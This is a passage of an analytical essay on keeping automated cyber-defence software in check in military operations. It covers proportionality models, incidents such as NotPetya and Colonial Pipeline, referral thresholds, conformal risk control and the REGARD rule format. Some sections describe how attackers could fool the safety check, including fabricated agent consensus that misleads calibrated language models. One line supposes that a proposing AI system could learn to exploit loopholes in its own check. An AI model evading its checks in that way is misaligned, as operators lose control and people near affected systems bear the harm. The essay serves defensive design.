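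Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations*, show how software might draw conclusions from such a map. Their ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and the relations between them, covers attacks on an enemy's AI systems. In their worked case, an enemy decision-support system shares computing infrastructure with civilian hospitals, so the model projects outages in the hospitals. One rule calls for measures to reduce the harm when its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe". A reviewer can trace which entries triggered the rule, which is useful after an accident. But the rule would not apply to a severe harm with a probability of 0.5, and the model includes the hospitals only because its makers entered them.

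### A fuzzy model of damage and advantage

Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020), in *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment*, automated the legal assessment of planned cyber operations. Their model estimates an operation's collateral damage and military advantage, then advises whether the damage would be excessive compared with the advantage. Because data on real cyber operations is scarce, they combined case studies of five past incidents with interviews of forty military commanders and observation of two exercises.

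The model uses fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false, while in fuzzy logic it can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Each term, such as "weak" for a target's defences, has a triangle with a lower limit l, a peak m and an upper limit h. The degree to which a score x fits the term is:

- (x − l) / (m − l) if x lies between l and m;
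- (h − x) / (h − m) if x lies between m and h;
- 0 outside the triangle.

In the model, "weak" runs from 0 to 0.6 with its peak at 0.3, and "strong" runs from 0.4 to 1 with its peak at 0.7. Defences that score 0.45 are weak to degree 0.5 and strong to degree 0.17, so the rules for weak and strong defences both apply, but to different degrees. The software combines their conclusions and takes a weighted average to get a single number.

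The rules form three layers, each of which feeds the next.

| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Example of a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects | 11, covering the objective, the target, its defences and connections, the cyber weapon, and any other system that might be hit | 7, covering the kind and probability of effects on the target and on the other system | If malware alters a weakly defended program that has no outside connections, success is very likely and there is no side effect |
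| Classification | 8, covering whether the objective is achieved and the effects from the first layer | 6, covering the size of the military advantage, collateral damage and military disadvantage, and whether each falls on people or things | If the objective is certain, the target will probably degrade and civilian effects are unlikely, advantage is high and collateral damage low |
| Verdict | 4, covering advantage and collateral damage, and whether each falls on people or things | 1, disproportional or not | If advantage is low and collateral damage high, and both concern only things, the operation is disproportional |

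"Military disadvantage" means unintended harm to one's own side, allies or neutrals. The second layer estimates it, but the third layer does not use it. The verdict would therefore leave out the loss of the soldiers' insulin in (c), as would a red line copied from the law. An assessor that adopted this model would have to take the estimate of that loss directly from the second layer.

The first layer can also represent little of a dependency graph. Its input places a target on a sliding scale from "not connected" to "connected" to other systems, which does not distinguish a link to an intensive care ward from a link to a car park. A person has to describe the system that might be harmed, so most of the forecasting happens before the model runs.

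Averaging can also remove a possible injury or death from the forecast. The model places kinds of effect on a number line, with injury or death at about 0.17, altering something at 0.28 and disclosing information at 0.39. If two rules apply equally, one predicting injury or death and the other disclosure, their average is 0.28, so the model would forecast "alter". Averages make sense for quantities such as the amount of damage, but not for categories with no natural order.

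### Two cases and four experts

In April 2019 four experts, each with more than 15 years of military and technical experience, judged two invented counter-terrorism operations. In one, terrorists plan to fly a drone carrying three kilograms of explosives into a president's speech in a city centre. The proposed operation uses malware to randomise the drone's speed and direction, so it would probably miss the president but might hit somebody else. Three experts called this disproportional and one called it proportional. The model also classified it as disproportional.

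In the other operation, a cargo ship carrying chemical weapons has to refuel at a civilian port. The attackers would flood the port's fuel pump with network traffic so that the ship cannot leave. All four experts considered this proportional, and the model gave the same result. This case resembles (e) more closely, since a cyber command interrupts civilian equipment to stop an enemy, and the pump is directly connected to a fuel distribution centre. The experts still proposed less risky options, including a boarding party. For the drone, they suggested taking full control and landing it somewhere safe, or moving the speech.

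Maathuis and colleagues reported an accuracy between 75% and 100%, which is the share of experts who agreed with the model in each case. The model gave only two verdicts, and random guessing would match the majority on both one time in four. The same experts supplied the input values, so the test could not show whether the model would work with values from an inventory or a sensor. Because the operations were fictional, nobody could check whether the forecast harm would have happened.

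The evaluation shows that the rules run from start to finish and that experienced people found the result sensible. Three of the four rated the model useful and the fourth was neutral. An earlier method from the same research, *Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations*, had a similarly limited test, with thirteen experts but only one case. Neither test can provide the rate of false flags or missed harm, which would take many cases with known outcomes. Bellemore nevertheless recommended that the Canadian forces try the 2020 model, a reasonable next step as long as nobody relies on its results in the meantime.

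### Later models with more numbers

Maathuis and Scharringa (2025), in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, replaced some of the expert judgment with learning from examples. Their neuro-fuzzy model adjusts the triangles to fit the examples, as a neural network adjusts its weights. It covers military operations in general, and its inputs are the expected injuries, deaths, damage to objects and military advantage. They trained four versions, which differ in how many verdicts are possible and whether psychological harm counts. The results below use F1, a score that falls with both false alarms and misses.

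| Possible verdicts | Psychological harm | Accuracy | F1 | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | Excluded | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Two | Included | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Four | Excluded | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Four | Included | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper barely describes the examples or how many there were. Including psychological harm lowers accuracy when there are two possible verdicts and raises it when there are four, and the paper doesn't convincingly explain why. Even the best version gets more than a quarter of its cases wrong, which would be far too many for a check that decides what runs automatically.

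*System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) uses system dynamics, which simulates how quantities build up over time. The inputs are injury, death and military advantage, each rated low, medium or high, and damage to objects, rated yes or no. A table based on expert judgment labels each of the 54 possible combinations as proportional or not. At every time step, the model draws a combination at random, looks up its label and adds the result to a running total. With physical harm only, 34 combinations are proportional and 20 are not. When psychological harm is included, 30 are proportional and 24 are not.

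A simulation of 100 steps found 37.0% disproportional verdicts in the first version and 44.4% in the second. These are the same shares as in the table (20 and 24 of 54 rows), so the simulation only reproduced it. The statistical tests confirm a difference that the experts had already written into four rows. In the basic model, earlier verdicts don't affect later inputs. Maathuis left calibration against historical operations to future work. The table could still help an assessor, because a lawyer can read all 54 rows and object to any of them, which isn't possible with a trained network.

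If the 2025 examples were divided in the same proportions as those in the first table, a program that always answered "proportional" would be right 63% of the time, compared with 72% for the best neuro-fuzzy model. Both later models start from the expected deaths and damage, so they help to judge a forecast, but the assessor still has to produce one from its graph.

### Turbines, ports and a pipeline

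No one appears to have tested an assessor's forecasts against real incidents, but past incidents show which arrows a graph would have needed.

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network. Their probable target was Ukrainian military communications, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022). The turbines kept producing electricity in automatic mode, according to Evwind, a trade site. Power Technology reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency had told a newspaper it expected no effect on grid stability, because network operators had other means of communication.

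A graph with no arrow from the modems to the turbines would have missed this effect, while one with an unlabelled arrow might have forecast the loss of 11 gigawatts, which never happened. The arrow needs a label showing what depends on the link, which here was remote monitoring and maintenance but not generation. The label also has to include any substitutes for the link. Many wind farms had no backup connection, and Enercon needed until 19 April to reconnect just over 95% of the affected turbines, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Losing the link did not cause an accident, but it made later accidents more dangerous because a turbine fault could have gone unnoticed for longer than usual during those eight weeks.

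The NotPetya malware spread much further. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid it in updates to a Ukrainian tax program. The shipping company Maersk had the program on a computer in Odessa. From there the malware reached the company's worldwide network and paralysed 17 of its 76 ports, according to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Cranes could not load or unload, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling, much like the medicine in (c). Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months.

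The losses from NotPetya spread to the infected companies' customers. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight listed firms that NotPetya hit directly, with reported costs totalling about $1.8 billion. They estimated that those firms' customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much. One of the eight, the drug company Merck, could not supply vaccines to the US public health agency. The harm fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers, and they found no significant effect on the customers' own customers.

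That last result gives some idea of how far an assessor should follow the arrows in a graph, since the effects were large one step beyond the infected firms but not two steps beyond. The result covers only profits, though, and a vaccine shortage could hurt someone without changing any company's accounts. NotPetya also shows that graphs stop being useful for code that spreads by itself, because nobody planning an operation against Ukrainian taxpayers would have had a map that included container terminals in New Jersey. Banning such code is safer than relying on a forecast of its effects.

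The Colonial Pipeline case is closest to the assessor's task because the operator's response stopped the fuel. In May 2021, criminals got into the company's office systems. An operations supervisor ordered a halt to keep the malware from reaching the network that controls the pipeline, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. The company shut roughly 5,500 miles of pipeline. The incident affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply and caused shortages at filling stations, according to Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response*.

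The supervisor knew that closing the Colonial pipeline would stop fuel deliveries, but it was harder to forecast how long the closure would last. Luczak's *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline* reports that the US pipeline regulator later proposed a penalty of $986,400 and alleged that poor preparation for manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the national effects. Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* explains that the regulator also alleged the company had not tested its communication plan for manual operation at six locations. A forecast therefore has to cover the restart as well as the first effect, since one command can stop a pipeline but restarting it may need crews in several states who have practised together.

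The assessor also has to forecast what happens if nobody responds. The supervisor did not know whether the malware had already reached the controls, where it might have caused more harm than stopping the flow. The halt broke no equipment, so a test for damage alone would have allowed it. The limit on disrupting essential services would have forbidden it if fuel supply was on the protected list, even if the alternative was a ruptured pipe. That limit should probably include an exception for a shutdown that prevents greater harm to the same service.

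### Why the whole plan needs one forecast

Maersk's network relied on about 150 domain controllers, servers that keep track of the network and control which users can access which systems. Each held a copy of the others' data, so if one failed, another could restore it. NotPetya wiped all but one at once. The remaining one was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline, and staff found it by telephoning hundreds of colleagues around the world. An attack can also destroy the dependency graph along with the machines, so the incident is a reason to keep a copy of the graph off the network.

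If defence software had proposed wiping the 150 servers one after another because they were infected, an assessor that checked each proposal against the original graph would have approved them all, since that graph always showed 149 other backups. An assessor that updated the graph after every step might have objected only at the last server, when no other backup remained. Only a forecast of the complete plan shows the problem before the first step. The attack on KA-SAT had the same structure. A technician might send one modem a legitimate management command without anyone else noticing. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the intruders sent such commands to a large number of modems simultaneously.

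Steps of different kinds can also combine to raise the risk. Suppose the infected laptop in (b) is the one that shows the night staff the temperature alarm from the medicine store. Disconnecting it alone does no harm while the store is cold, and restarting the controller alone carries the original risk of one in 1,100. If the software does both, nobody sees the alarm, so the second factor in the formula rises from 0.05 to nearly 1. The risk becomes about 0.02 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.018, or one in 56, twenty times the original. Yet (b) on its own looks like a cyber-only action that could run automatically.

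The software could also remove most of the added risk by restarting the controller and confirming that the compressor is running before it disconnects the laptop. But the infected laptop would then stay online for at least two more minutes, and the fastest intruders can move to another machine in less time than that. The clinic could avoid the choice by sending the alarm to a telephone.

Forecasting every combination quickly becomes impractical. Each step can succeed or fail, so a plan with five steps has 2⁵ = 32 possible outcomes and one with twenty steps has more than a million. The assessor can skip most of them, because steps interact only if their arrows lead to the same point, as (b) and (c) both lead to the medicine store. This shortcut depends on the graph including every arrow, because a missing one can hide an interaction as well as a single effect.

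Plans also change after approval. The NATO agent described earlier adjusts its plan when a step fails, and several agents may act on neighbouring systems at the same time. If one agent disconnects the laptop at 02:00 and another proposes the restart at 02:10, neither proposal contains both steps. The assessor therefore has to forecast the combined effects of each new proposal and every action that people or software have already taken and not reversed.

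## Setting a cautious threshold under uncertainty

Even if the forecast is right that restarting the cooling controller has a 1 in 1,100 chance of spoiling the medicine, someone still has to decide how likely harm must be before the assessor flags a response. Prescott wanted this check to be conservative. A conservative assessor raises many false flags to avoid missing a few harms, and it flags any response whose risk is unknown. For example, if the inventory has no entry for a machine, the assessor cannot put a useful upper limit on the chance of harm, so it stops the response.

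### When a referral is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a response causes harm, H the cost of that harm, and D the cost of referring the response to a person. D includes the reviewer's attention and whatever the attack does while the response waits. Running the response automatically has an expected cost of pH, while a reviewer who catches every harm costs D. The assessor should therefore refer the response when pH is greater than D, or

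p > D/H

Real reviewers miss things. If the reviewer catches only a fraction r of harms, a referral costs D + (1 − r)pH, because the harms that the reviewer misses still happen. This is less than pH when

p > D/(rH)

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on such rules back to Chow's 1970 work, which balanced a program's errors against the cases it declines to decide. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) still arrives at the same comparison, in which consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. Here the reduction is rpH, and D takes the place of the fee.

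If H is 10,000 times D, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and the restart's risk is about nine times that. If the store holds only bandages, H might be 100 times D, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 100. This comparison alone would then not justify referring the restart to a commander. An assessor therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

The second formula has the odd effect of sending fewer responses for review when the reviewer is less reliable. If the reviewer catches only half of all harms, the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. This happens because the formula compares only running the response with asking a reviewer about it, and omits the option of dropping it. When reviewers are unreliable, perhaps because they trust the software too readily, a dangerous response may belong in the forbidden tier or need better reviewers.

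### Why a red line needs a probability

A red line forbids a response regardless of its benefit. If the orders forbid opening a breaker that feeds an intensive care ward, the breaker stays closed however much the attackers would lose. But the assessor is rarely certain what a breaker feeds. Applying the line only when harm is certain would forbid almost nothing, while applying it at any probability above zero would forbid everything, since even blocking an address has a tiny chance of hurting someone. The orders therefore need to set a probability above which harm counts as "expected" and no benefit can justify the response.

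This is an old difficulty in ethics, and it also arises in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes how tiny probabilities of violating a very weighty constraint can dominate a decision, and counts this as a problem for moral theories of every kind. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observed that abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty needed for an attack as one particular threshold, "certain enough", which leaves the number unspecified.

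The US military has set numerical thresholds for bombing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis. At the first three, the risk of a serious wound must be below 10% for an unprotected person standing on open ground in a summer uniform. At the fourth, blast must cause less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings. If an estimate is "high", analysts move to the next level. The instruction had no joint method for cyber operations and required commands to develop one with US Cyber Command.

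A limit of 10% is not directly comparable with one of 1 in 10,000, because people still decide whether to drop the bomb after a "low" estimate, whereas an unflagged cyber response runs automatically. The 10% also excludes weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions. According to a footnote, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, which a blast radius calculation would not reveal. An assessor's p should therefore include the chance that the address belongs to a different machine from the one in the inventory.

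A threshold that applies to each response separately also lets small risks add up. If 2,000 responses run in a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 18%. The orders can cap the total forecast risk for a day as well as the risk of each response.

### Thirty thousand harmless runs

Showing from experience that a kind of response is safe takes a great many runs. Suppose that a response has run n times without harm, and that each run was an independent trial with the same probability p of causing harm. The chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the probability of harm, a result known as the rule of three. To show that the rate of harm is below 1 in 10,000, the base therefore needs about 30,000 harmless runs. If one run has caused harm, the bound rises to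 about 4.7/n, and the base would need about 47,000 runs.

At 2,000 proposals a day, the base could collect 30,000 runs in 15 days, but most would involve blocking addresses or disconnecting laptops and would provide no evidence about cooling controllers. If the controller restarts once a year, collecting 30,000 restarts from it would take 30,000 years. Pooling records from many bases helps only if their controllers are alike, and one site may have a connection that others lack, such as the clinic's forgotten link to the file server. For rare physical responses, the evidence has to come mainly from engineers who know the equipment and have tested it.

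The 3/n figure is an upper confidence bound, and an assessor can use such bounds for every number in a forecast. The earlier estimate that one restart in 50 fails might rest on one failure in 50 restarts. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 9%, which raises the estimated chance of spoiled medicine from one in 1,100 to about one in 240, even if the other two factors are exact. A cautious assessor compares the higher estimate with the threshold.

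The bound is valid only if future restarts resemble past ones. Thousands of restarts on normal days would not have revealed that the controller needs the file server, which was down only because of the intrusion. An attacker who learns what the controller needs can create the same situation on purpose.

### Two hundred flags a day

A low threshold produces many flags. Suppose the defence software makes 2,000 proposals a day and 1% of them, or 20, would cause physical harm. Suppose also that the assessor flags 99% of the harmful proposals and 10% of the harmless ones.

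- It flags 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 harmful responses.
- It flags 0.10 × 1,980 = 198 harmless ones.
- It lets through 0.2 harmful responses, or one every five days.

That makes about 218 flags a day, of which 9% are true. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes almost eleven hours.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same pattern. Because real intrusions are rare, a detector's usefulness depends more on its false alarm rate than on its detection rate. The table shows how changing the two rates affects reviewers.

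| Harmful responses detected | False flag rate | Flags a day | Share that are true | Review time a day | Missed harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 10% | 218 | 9% | 10.9 hours | One every 5 days |
| 99% | 1% | 40 | 50% | 2.0 hours | One every 5 days |
| 99.9% | 30% | 614 | 3% | 30.7 hours | One every 50 days |

Even the first row is not cautious enough for a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The assessor leaves 1,782 responses unflagged, and 0.2 of them are harmful, or about one in 8,900. If the reviewer catches everything, the referral rule would also send the average unflagged response to a person, which would take 100 hours of review a day. The average is misleading, though, because the missed harms probably come mostly from responses that touch operational technology. The base could review all of those without also reviewing the blocked addresses.

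The calculation also treats D as fixed, but D is higher when other referrals are already waiting. On average a new flag arrives every six or seven minutes, which one reviewer can handle, but attacks come in bursts. If ten flags arrive together, the reviewer finishes the last one after 30 minutes, about as long as the average breakout time.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied this problem for social media, where software decides which posts to send to human reviewers. They showed that fixed thresholds are inefficient when arrivals and staffing fluctuate. Their algorithm refers a post only if the weighted loss that review would avoid exceeds the loss from the added delay. It estimates the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. They assumed that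 reviewers always judge correctly, so r is 1.

Raising the threshold as the queue grows would be dangerous for physical effects, though it is a sensible way to allocate moderators. Attackers could provoke a few hundred harmless flags and wait for the assessor to let a harmful response through. The base can instead keep the threshold fixed and review the responses with the largest pH first. There is little evidence on this from security operations. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, includes a 2019 method for choosing alerts when analysts have limited time, but the method's test used a simulated queue and threats that did not change.

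### Choosing among plausible models

Often the assessor's main doubt is which description of the base is true, and a margin around one number does not capture that. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping every theory that remains plausible given the data and acting on the one that predicts the most harm (*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*). They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can be wrong, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of harm is at least as high as the right member's.

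The method ranks theories by probability and lists as plausible each one whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all the likelier ones. If the fraction is low enough, the true theory has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of always staying on the list. As long as it does, the highest risk forecast by any listed theory is an upper bound on the true risk.

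Suppose the assessor gives a 99.5% probability to the theory that nothing depends on the infected laptop in (b), and 0.5% to the theory that a technician left it running the clinic's ventilation, in which case disconnecting it would have a 90% chance of hurting a patient. With a cut-off of 1%, the assessor drops the second theory and disconnects the laptop. With a cut-off of 0.1%, it keeps the theory, forecasts a 90% risk and flags the response. Averaging the two theories, weighted by their probabilities, gives a risk of 0.45%, which is 45 times the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so averaging also flags the response. When the threshold is this low, taking the worst case is more cautious than averaging only if the cut-off is also very low.

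A very low cut-off can block useful actions as well as harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options and "exploded" if a reward exceeded a limit. With a cut-off close to zero, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. The agent exploded often when the cut-off was close to 1, because the check rejected few actions. Bengio and colleagues list preventing excessive caution as an open problem.

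The guarantee allows the data to change over time, so an attacker who adapts does not automatically break it. But it requires the original list to include a correct theory with a probability above zero, and the software to calculate exactly how the evidence changes each theory's probability. It fails if an attacker does something that no listed theory describes. Software that only approximates the probabilities may also have loopholes that the system proposing the actions could learn to exploit.

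### Declining to choose

Software can also abstain from acting when its evidence looks weak. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies this to incident response. A language model suggests several actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each. If the predictions differ widely, the system abstains. It then tests the best candidate in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network) or asks an expert, and uses the result to suggest new actions. On four public datasets, the system shortened recovery by up to 30% compared with general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

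Hammar and colleagues set the threshold using past cases in which the system's choice would have been wrong. If new cases come independently from the same source, the probability of acting on a wrong choice does not exceed a chosen limit. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 such past cases, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. With fewer cases, the system always abstains.

An action is "wrong" here if it does not shorten the expected recovery. Restarting the cooling controller might shorten recovery and still spoil the medicine, so the guarantee does not cover physical harm unless someone calibrates the system on physical harms. The model's predictions can also agree because they share the same mistake, such as leaving out the file server. Calibration accounts for such mistakes only at the rate they occurred in the past cases.

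### Conformal risk control and its assumptions

Conformal risk control is a general way to set a threshold from past cases. In the version by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, a dial λ sets how cautious the system is, and each of n past cases has a loss at each setting. The method picks the lowest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × (average loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit on the expected loss in the next case. For the assessor, the loss is 1 if it lets a harmful response through and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. If m of the past cases are missed harms at a given setting, the condition becomes (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With α at 1 in 10,000, the base needs 9,999 past proposals and a setting that misses no harm in any of them. That is a third of what the rule of three requires, because the guarantee holds on average over possible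 sets of past cases and does not offer 95% confidence for the particular set that the base collected.

The limit also applies to all proposals together, harmful and harmless. The assessor that missed one harmful response every five days let through an average of 0.2 a day out of 2,000 proposals, which is exactly 1 in 10,000. An assessor could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still miss 1% of harmful responses.

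The method assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. It also assumes that the loss never rises as caution increases. Attackers who act after the base has set its threshold break the first assumption. If they notice that the defence software restarts a controller after a certain alarm, they can trigger that alarm at the worst moment, and the new cases no longer resemble the old ones.

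Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured the effect of such interference. They calibrated language models so that a set of candidate answers to a multiple-choice question contained the right one 90% of the time. When the models were shown fabricated messages in which other agents all backed the same wrong answer, the rate fell to 74%. Among the less certain questions that the guarantee had still covered, it fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker who targeted the uncertain tenth of questions could do most of this damage while lowering the overall rate by only four points, so a defender who monitored the overall rate might not notice.

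Hu and Su's system was supposed to act alone when only one answer remained and otherwise ask a person. Under attack, it sometimes acted on the attacker's answer. Recalibrating it on data from the attack restored the 90%, but it then referred almost every question to a person, and a defender seldom has such data in advance. They tested fairly small open models on exam-style questions, so their percentages do not apply to the base. The flaw, however, would affect any assessor whose scores an attacker can influence after calibration.

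Other repairs help more against drift than against an opponent. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses adaptive conformal inference, which changes the threshold after every outcome. Each error makes the system more cautious, and each success relaxes it slightly. The assessor would have to miss a harm before it became more cautious, and a patient attacker could stay quiet until it had relaxed. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the safety margin to cover other agents' reactions to a new plan. This works if those reactions stay within a known bound, but attackers have no reason to stay within one.

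*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that maintain machinery, computes its interval for a machine's remaining life from sensor readings alone, so malicious text cannot shift it. It does not treat the interval as a probability while the system is running, because an attack on the readings would void the statistical guarantee. The base could similarly give the assessor a temperature probe that is not on the network, and use the conformal limit to tune the assessor on ordinary days without relying on it during an attack.

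### When caution causes the harm

Delaying a response can also cause deaths, so a flag is not always the safe choice assumed so far. Hammar and colleagues point out that a few minutes' delay can let ransomware encrypt systems or spread. If the malware is heading for the clinic's controllers, holding back the restart may be more likely to spoil the medicine than restarting.

The referral rule already accounts for this objection, because D includes what the attack does during the wait. We can write D = A + qK, where A is the burden on the reviewer's attention, q is the chance that waiting lets the attack do further harm, and K is the size of that harm. If A is 1 and H and K are both 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,000 when waiting adds no risk. If waiting adds a 1% risk, D is 101 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. The restart, at 1 in 1,100, falls below that threshold, so it should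 run at once if judged on these quantities alone.

Including the harm from waiting weakens the statistical guarantees. When a flag can cause harm, the total loss may rise with caution, and Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the loss under their method can then exceed its limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restores a guarantee with an extra error term that shrinks in proportion to √(log m/n), where m is now the number of settings on the dial and n is the number of past cases. With 100 settings and 10,000 past cases, that term is about 2% before constants, or 200 times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

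It also becomes unclear which estimate is cautious, because a high estimate of p leads to more flags while a high estimate of q leads to fewer. Attackers could make an intrusion look more urgent than it is to get a harmful response past the assessor, so a high estimate of q alone should not lift a flag on a physical effect. Commanders can instead approve narrow exceptions in advance, like the one for a protective pipeline shutdown.

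The base can also make waiting less risky. While the commander telephones the clinic, the software could block traffic from the office network to the cooling controller, provided that the controller can run without it. If the block cuts q from 1% to 0.01%, D falls from 101 to 2 and the threshold returns to 1 in 5,000, so the restart is again worth a commander's time.

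## Turning red lines into rules a machine can check

An officer knows roughly what "never interrupt a hospital" covers, but a program needs a rule that specifies which part of a proposal to examine, which values count as a hospital, and what to do if the information is missing. *REGARD* ("Rules of EngaGement for Automated cybeR Defense") presents a rule format for this purpose. Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023) designed it after finding no intrusion response system with a second layer that constrained the actions the system planned.

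### How REGARD checks a proposal

REGARD extends the NATO-style defence agent described earlier, in which one component plans a response and another executes it. REGARD sits between the two:

1. The planning component sends the proposed action, its source and its target.
2. REGARD compares these with rules that a domain expert has stored in a database.
3. It produces a final action, which may be the original action, a modified one or a refusal.
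4. The execution component carries out the final action.

Each rule has an "if" part (ID, source, action and scope) and a "then" part (constraint, final action and handler). The example in the table comes from a rule that protects a website.

| Field | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID | The rule's name | WEB-FE-XSS-1 |
| Source | The user or network address behind the action | Any |
| Action | Create, read, update or delete | Delete |
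| Scope | The part of the system that the rule covers | "/", meaning the whole site |
| Constraint | Allow, deny, or allow and log | Deny |
| Final action | What to do if the rule applies | Return a "not found" error |
| Handler | An optional program for more complicated checks | None |

REGARD blocks any attempt to delete anything on the site and returns an error. A template for each protected system lists the values that make sense for that system, such as the commands a web server accepts.

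Panigrahi and colleagues distinguish actions that can run automatically, actions that need an operator's confirmation, and actions that must never run. These match the automatic, commander and forbidden tiers. But their list of constraint values has no entry for "confirm". They say the web interface can ask an administrator for input but don't explain how an action would wait for the answer. The planning component also sends its proposals without waiting for a reply, which lets it handle more of them. To support a commander tier, the software would have to hold each proposal, notify the commander and discard the proposal if the answer came too late.

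REGARD rejects any action that no rule permits. This is safer than listing banned actions, because nobody has to foresee every harmful response, but the expert has to write a rule for every useful one. If the defence software proposes a new and better response during an attack, REGARD will reject it.

When several rules match, REGARD applies the strictest. For example, if one rule forbids deleting anything under "/users" and another permits deleting "/users/admin", REGARD refuses the deletion. A careless permission therefore cannot override a red line. *Agentao* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, similarly prevents broader permissions from overriding some restrictions. But a narrow permission can never serve as an exception to a broad ban, so the expert has to rewrite the ban to allow one.

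In the first of two case studies, REGARD stops the planning component from deleting a website's product pages and from reading its administrators' directory. In the second, it blocks a change to firewall rules and a connection to a server that looks up internet addresses. All four rules are bans, and REGARD refuses all four proposals. It would have refused them even with an empty rule database, because it refuses whatever no rule permits. The case studies therefore explain how to write rules, but they don't show that REGARD can tell a permitted response from a forbidden one. Panigrahi and colleagues measured no error rates or response times.

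### Rules for the five responses

The base could write its rules in the same form if it added "confirm" to the constraints. The source in every row is the defence software.

| ID | Action | Scope | Constraint | Final action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NET-BLOCK (a) | Block | Any address outside the base | Allow and log | Block the address |
| NET-LAPTOP (b) | Disconnect | Any machine under "/office/laptops" | Allow and log | Disconnect the machine |
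| OT-COOLING (c) | Restart | "/clinic/cooling" | Confirm | Hold for the commander |
| EXT-DELETE (d) | Delete | Any machine outside the base | Deny | Refuse |
| OT-BREAKER (e) | Open | Any circuit breaker | Confirm | Hold for the commander |
| OT-WARD | Open | Any breaker listed as feeding intensive care | Deny | Refuse |

If the breaker in (e) also feeds the intensive care ward, both breaker rules match and the ban takes precedence. The drawback of this principle is that the deletion rule blocks (d) even if the country hosting the server has asked for the malware to be removed. Adding a rule that permits deletion with consent would not change that.

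These rules depend on names and paths, which may be poor indicators of a response's effects. The laptop that might be running the clinic's ventilation is under "/office/laptops", so NET-LAPTOP would let the software disconnect it. A similar rule for office servers would let the software shut down the file server that the cooling controller needs at startup.

Text matching causes errors of its own. In REGARD's published code, a rule matches if its text appears anywhere in the proposal. A rule that permits an action on the address 10.10.10.20 would also permit it on 10.10.10.200, a different machine. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) suggests detecting file deletion by searching a program for commands such as "rm", but a program can delete files without them.

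The assessor's forecast therefore has to include labels for each proposal before the rules apply. The labels might include whether a physical effect is likely, which essential services could stop, and which country the target is in. REGARD's optional handler could fetch these labels. *ActGov* (2026) uses a similar division of work for AI agents, in which a language model only labels certain features of an action, such as where a value came from, and fixed rules determine whether the action may run.

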